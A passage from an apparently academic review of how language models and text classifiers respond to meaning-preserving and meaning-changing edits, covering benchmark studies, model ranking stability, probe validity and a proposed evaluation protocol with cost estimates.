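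Raganato and colleagues' stability test is also lenient. It checks whether changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right are about equally common. A model that guesses at random can pass because its changes balance out, even if its individual answers are unstable. The fourth version negates the question, which flips the correct answer. Raganato and colleagues could have obtained a paired measurement by counting how often each model's answer flipped with it.

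In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested edits that should and shouldn't matter. Six models from 2025 wrote programs for 50 problems after successive edits to the instructions. One set of edits deleted 10% of the remaining words at each of ten steps, and 85% of the resulting programs still passed the original tests. Another replaced words such as "max" with "min", and only 54% of the programs stopped passing. They conclude that the models often treat decisive changes as noise.

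Ismailov and Asanova describe the deletions as removing 90% of the instructions, but each of the ten deletions removed only 10% of the remaining words, which leaves about 35% of the original. It is also unclear what a model should do with such incomplete instructions. The 54% figure probably overstates how often models reacted correctly, because any program that failed the old tests counted as a reaction, even if it didn't solve the new problem. Between 8% and 15% of programs failed before any edits. The models may also have memorised some of these public problems, since pass rates fell by 10 to 21 points when a neutral name replaced the descriptive function name in the prompt.

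### Rankings under different edits

The choice of edits can also determine which model looks most robust. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied harmless edits to widely used tests. The next table gives the largest fall in accuracy within each group of edits, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Word-level edits include typos and split words, and padding adds characters such as spaces or quotation marks around the question.

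| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3% | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 21.6% | 0.0% |

Of the eight models tested, GPT-5 was the most robust against padding but the least robust against paraphrases. Llama 3.1 8B was the least robust against padding and showed no drop in performance on paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's standardised wording may have made the questions easier. These results conflict with the conclusion of *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that different kinds of edit mostly act as interchangeable noise.

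Romanou and colleagues report that a single kind of edit changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found more stable rankings among 23 models, with a Kendall's tau of 0.99 on the knowledge test MMLU after changes to sentence structure and 0.87 on the reading test SQuAD. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Romanou and colleagues would count even one swapped pair as a changed ranking. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.99 means that about one pair changed places, and 0.87 means about 16. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, accuracy on MMLU fell by 7.7 points after word changes and by 1.6 after changes to sentence structure.

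Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers comes from the edits rather than from some questions being harder than others. For some models the share reaches about half, but it depends strongly on accuracy. Suppose a model always gets 96 of 100 questions right and gets the other four right in half of their versions. The edits then account for 51% of the variation. If another model has the same four unstable questions but always gets 50 of the others right and 46 wrong, the share is only 4%. Comparisons of models with very different accuracy should therefore also include the number of unstable questions.

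### A concrete protocol

A study of robust training could better separate the competing explanations by combining these methods. The following protocol compares a normally trained classifier, a robustly trained one, and a third trained with an ordinary regulariser, such as random shifts of the word vectors. Comparison with the third shows whether any benefit is specific to adversarial training.

1. Make both kinds of edit to the same texts, with the same number of changed words. Use synonyms, wider rewordings, antonyms and meaning-changing edits without antonyms, such as negation or exchanging subject and object.
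2. Have at least three people label every edited text without seeing the model's prediction or the original label. Drop texts on which they disagree. The human ratings of existing attacks make this step necessary even for supposed synonyms.
3. Draw some edits at random and find others by attacking each classifier afresh. Random edits measure typical behaviour, and attacks measure the worst case. Give both attacks the same number of attempts, and report the two sets of rates separately.
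4. Take at least one source of synonyms and one of antonyms that no training method used. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that the benefits of training language models to answer consistently did not carry over from the training data to different test data, so results on familiar edits can be misleading.
5. Compare classifiers with similar accuracy on unaltered texts, choosing them on separate validation data. Calculate both rates on texts that all of them label correctly, and report accuracy on all texts alongside. Matching accuracy still leaves room for large differences. Six robot-control models that Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, tested had success rates within 1.6 points of one another on standard instructions but up to 31 points apart on paraphrased ones.
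6. Train each classifier at least five times from different random starting points. Repeated SAFER runs varied by about 1.6 points in antonym success for BERT on MNLI. With that much variation in both methods, five runs each can reliably detect a difference of about 3 points, while a difference of 1 point would take about 40 runs each.
7. Add a representation test that includes an intervention, and check whether the prediction responds.

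*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why the representation test needs more than an accurate probe. Klein trained probes to predict a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service from a language model's activations, using reviews in which opinions of service and food usually agreed. Many probes predicted the opinion of service about equally well, but some also responded strongly to opinions of food. For the probes statistically as accurate as the best one on Qwen2.5-7B, editing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the score gap between good and bad service. Accuracy could not reveal this, because a probe that responds a little to the opinion of food can still rank every good-service review above every bad-service one.

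Every near-best probe also responded fully to edits of the service opinion, so testing only those edits would have missed the problem too. When Klein trained the probes on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated, most of the consistent shift disappeared. A sentiment probe in a robust classifier needs the same paired test, with synonyms that should leave its score unchanged and antonyms that should change it.

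Klein edited the text, which shows what the probe responds to but not what the model uses. To test what the model uses, a researcher can run the antonym version of a review through the classifier, replace the part of its activations along the probe's direction with the value from the original review, and see whether the prediction returns to the old label. As a control, the researcher can make a change of the same size in a random direction. If only the change along the probe's direction restores the old label, the classifier probably uses that information. If neither change does, the probe may have found information that the classifier doesn't use.

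### What the protocol costs

Human labelling is likely to be the largest expense. Estimating a rate to within 4 percentage points takes about 600 texts for each kind of edit, and some candidate edits will fail the checks. In Klein's four main settings, the two language models used as judges accepted between 41% and 93% of the edits. At those rates, 600 usable texts require 645 to 1,463 candidates. With two kinds of edit, three raters and half a minute per judgement, labelling takes 32 to 73 hours. Language models could screen out the worst candidates first, but Klein's judges agreed with each other only poorly to moderately, so they can't replace people.

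Fresh attacks add to the labelling time because they produce different texts for each classifier. Three training methods with five runs each give 15 classifiers. Labelling 100 successful synonym attacks and 100 successful antonym attacks per classifier, again with three raters, takes another 75 hours. Researchers can save time by labelling fewer texts, but the estimates will be less precise.

The evaluation takes a moderate amount of computing for BERT. TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review, so attacking all 15 classifiers on 600 reviews would take about 10 million queries. Large language models need much more computing per query, and training them five times with each method is often impractical. Testing finished models takes less. Romanou and colleagues carried out more than 1,800 test runs in total, and estimate that those on open models took about 300 hours on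 a single graphics processor. A smaller study could drop the wider rewordings and use fewer texts, but it would still need checked labels and both kinds of edit to distinguish better understanding from reduced sensitivity.
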